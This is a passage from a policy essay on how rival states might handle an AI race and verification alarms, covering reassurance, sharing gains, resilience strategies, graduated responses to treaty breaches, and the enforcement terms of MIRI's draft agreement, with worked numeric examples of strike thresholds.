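| What the rival knows | Chance of trampling | Chance of misuse it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three for certain | 24% | 100% |
| The leader is on track | 40% | 60% |
| The leader is on track and a decisive advantage is possible | 80% | 30% |

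At first the leader needs no reassurance measures. If inspectors then confirm that the leader is on track, it has to persuade the rival that the chance of misuse is at most 60%. If the rival also becomes certain that a decisive advantage is possible, the limit falls to 30%. Verification can therefore make reassurance harder by removing the doubts that kept the rival calm. If inspectors instead found that the leader was nowhere near success, the danger would fall towards zero.

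Inspectors could resolve doubts about a country's AI progress, but Fearon's reasons for thinking that AI could not defeat a nuclear deterrent would still apply after an alarm. A government that accepted those reasons might not need a promise of restraint. Also, a rival that expected the advantage to be temporary would need restraint only until it caught up.

Given these numbers, it is better to arrange restraint before inspections begin. A leader that waited for the alarm would have to offer much more, and an aggressive leader would have a strong reason to make the same offer to buy time.

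### Making second place tolerable

The leading state could also make losing the race less bad for its rival. In the earlier worked example, state A gets 0.1 if state B builds superintelligence and 0.5 if A strikes. If B's success left A with 0.6, A would not strike even if it were certain that B was about to succeed. B might offer A money, access to the system or a say in how it was used. In Tan's model, sharing the prize similarly weakens the incentive to deploy first.

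A promise to share faces a commitment problem, because B could stop sharing once it had won. If a broken promise would leave A with 0.1 and A values a strike at 0.5, A will prefer waiting only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to keep its word. B could reduce the trust required by giving A some of the benefits early, in a form that B couldn't easily take back.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 report by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, gives another reason to arrange this in advance. In their model, until AGI arrives, two states repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Detection deters cheating less as AGI approaches, because less time is left to punish it. Near the end, the only measures that still work may be those that affect what a state gets after AGI arrives. Sytsma and Moon recommend developing these measures while the threat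 of detection and punishment can still reinforce them.

One possibility would be to deny a share of the gains to any state caught cheating, which would require verification to establish who cheated. This would deter only a state that thought it might lose the race even if it cheated, because a state that cheated and won would control the gains itself.

Sharing does not require inspections, but it weakens the threat of a strike, which deters B from building in the worked example. If A would be content with B's success, B has less to fear from detection. An agreement would then need another penalty for a breach, or it would have to make B give up so much that building was no longer worthwhile.

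*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by MIRI, offers a different kind of benefit, one that states could receive at once without trusting a future winner to be generous. Members would stop developing more capable AI, and could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But these benefits would do little to restrain a government that believed it could get all the gains of superintelligence by cheating.

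### Keeping rivals level

If the two states stayed close in capability, neither could gain a decisive advantage. One way to keep them close would be to build limits into AI hardware. Patell and Guest cite work by Aarne and Petrie on chips that could preserve a balance of power even if one country would otherwise advance much faster. The chips' designers think the hardware might still need several years of development.

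A balance between rivals requires continuing verification, because a government that can't measure a rival's progress won't know whether they are still level. Small breaches also matter more when rivals are level, which is why Gan's pause can fail between equally capable countries however good the monitoring is. Armstrong and his co-authors found a related danger in races where hostile competitors could see that they were close and cut back on safety to stay ahead.

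After an alarm, restoring the balance might require the leader to share the system its rival feared. That could remove the reason for a strike, but two governments would then have a technology that they may be unable to control. The alternative is for the leader to stop development, which it could do only if it trusted its rival to stop too.

### Resilience

Mazarr doubts that a government would ever face a single, decisive alarm. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no one moment would offer absolute dominance. In February 2026 he saw no sign that the American or Chinese government expected such a moment. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts considered the spread and use of AI as important as having the best model. He concedes that leaders who came to believe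 in a sudden advantage might attack.

Under his proposal, which he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also learn as much as possible about foreign programmes and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would prepare its society and AI industry to survive attacks and accidents, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and spare capacity.

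Mazarr presents this as an alternative to the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to keep the peace. He argues that such threats reverse the logic of the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain from striking first. He also thinks neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

The promise not to attack would be weakest when it mattered most, because a state that expected to lose its independence would give up little by breaking it. Resilience is more promising because it doesn't depend on the rival's good faith. In the worked example, defences that raised A's position after B's success from 0.1 to 0.5 would remove the reason to strike, just as a guaranteed share would. But A would have to believe its defences could withstand a superintelligence that nobody had yet seen.

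Resilience can work without verification, but one form of it, hiding and dispersing AI facilities as Mazarr suggests, conflicts with the rest of the proposal. If both countries did this, it would be harder for each to learn about the other and for inspectors to rule out secret data centres. Spare equipment and stronger defences would avoid that conflict but would also make a strike less effective as a punishment for cheating.

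The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout has similar aims. It calls for making the AI industry more resilient and finding ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without slowing AI development. It puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller explains that the name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country that could ride out an attack didn't have to respond at once. In the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s their arsenals were much more likely to survive one, so leaders had more options in a crisis.

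Frelinger describes time as an asset, and Rideout could support verification by giving governments more of it. A government confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough could wait for inspectors to go back and check an alarm. However, nuclear forces took roughly a decade to become this secure. If an intelligence explosion took only months, a state would need its defences ready beforehand, without knowing exactly what they had to stop.

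Both strategies therefore depend partly on a slow transition. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) examines seven types of strategy, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each relies on unresolved assumptions. He recommends preserving the ability to change course, because a government that commits too early or too late loses options. That is sensible advice before an alarm, but it leaves open how long a government can safely wait after one.

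### What to do after an alarm

Governments could agree on a sequence of responses in advance. The accused state would first explain what the inspectors had found. If the explanation was unconvincing, inspectors could demand a *challenge inspection*, which means immediate access to the suspected site. The other state would act only if they confirmed a breach, first demanding a halt, then imposing penalties, and finally considering force.

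Consultation can begin without a verification system. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) argues that the United States and China both want to avoid a war caused by misunderstanding, and suggests building on their November 2024 agreement that people, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But Sytsma and Moon's report for RAND emphasises that a government can't prove it is complying if it can't see what its own companies are doing. If a company broke the limit without official approval, early consultation would let its government stop the work.

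A demand to halt needs verification, as a challenge inspection does, because a state can announce that it has stopped a training run while moving the work elsewhere. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips were idle and find out whether anyone had copied the model. If they could, the suspicious state would have a better option than attacking or taking its rival's word.

Each step also takes time. Suppose inspectors take two months to notice a breach. The governments then spend a week on consultation, 24 days arranging access (the maximum under the 2015 Iran deal), two weeks confirming a halt and three months waiting for sanctions to work. The total is about 6.5 months, which fits easily within Gan's response window of 12 months at the start of a pause. By the end of the second year the window is only 5.7 months, so the last step would finish too late.

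Graduated penalties best suit early and minor breaches. For a late breach, both states could agree that the suspected work must stop during consultation and inspection. A temporary halt would delay an innocent developer, but it would give both governments time to learn the facts before deciding whether to go to war. The host government might refuse to halt the work, which would be evidence of a breach, though it could also refuse because it feared espionage.

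### MIRI's enforcement terms

The violations covered by MIRI's draft agreement vary widely in seriousness. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could break this rule without being close to building superintelligence.

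The draft provides for challenge inspections and ordinary international pressure such as sanctions and visa bans. It would also allow members to disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. A separate article on settling disputes is meant to minimize such "Protective Actions".

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. This reflects who has power over AI, but if one accused the other, the accused would hold one of the two original seats. The draft also supports independent verification by both countries, so each might reach its own verdict and act on it. The council could add other members, though they would need to be independent enough for both countries to accept their judgement.

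The threat of force could help deter a smaller state. The United States and China could combine their intelligence and economic power, and in the draft agreement such a coalition is expected to persuade other countries to join or to suppress their most dangerous projects. But a legal right to use force would not make it much safer for either power to attack the other, since both have nuclear weapons. A government that did not believe such a threat before the agreement probably still would not believe it afterwards.

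*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an agreement may not have to be enforced by force. Once leaders understand how dangerous an arms race would be, fear of the resulting conflict may be enough to make them comply. This is plausible for governments that share that understanding and trust inspectors to find cheating, but fear would not restrain a government that expected to win before anyone could respond.

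Authorisation could also give an excuse to a state that already wanted to attack. In the worked example, A strikes if it puts the danger above 56%. If authorisation reduced the diplomatic backlash and so raised the value of a strike to A from 0.5 to 0.6, the threshold would fall to 44% and A would attack on weaker evidence. Iranian officials made a similar complaint in June 2025, when they said Israel had used the IAEA board's resolution as a pretext.

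An agreement could limit this danger by authorising force only after independent inspectors had confirmed a serious breach and the accused had refused to halt. It would also have to punish attacks made without the inspectors' confirmation. If those penalties reduced the value of an unauthorised strike to 0.4, A would need to estimate the danger at more than 67% before attacking alone. The difference between the two thresholds would give A a reason to wait for the inspectors, provided they could report before the response window closed.
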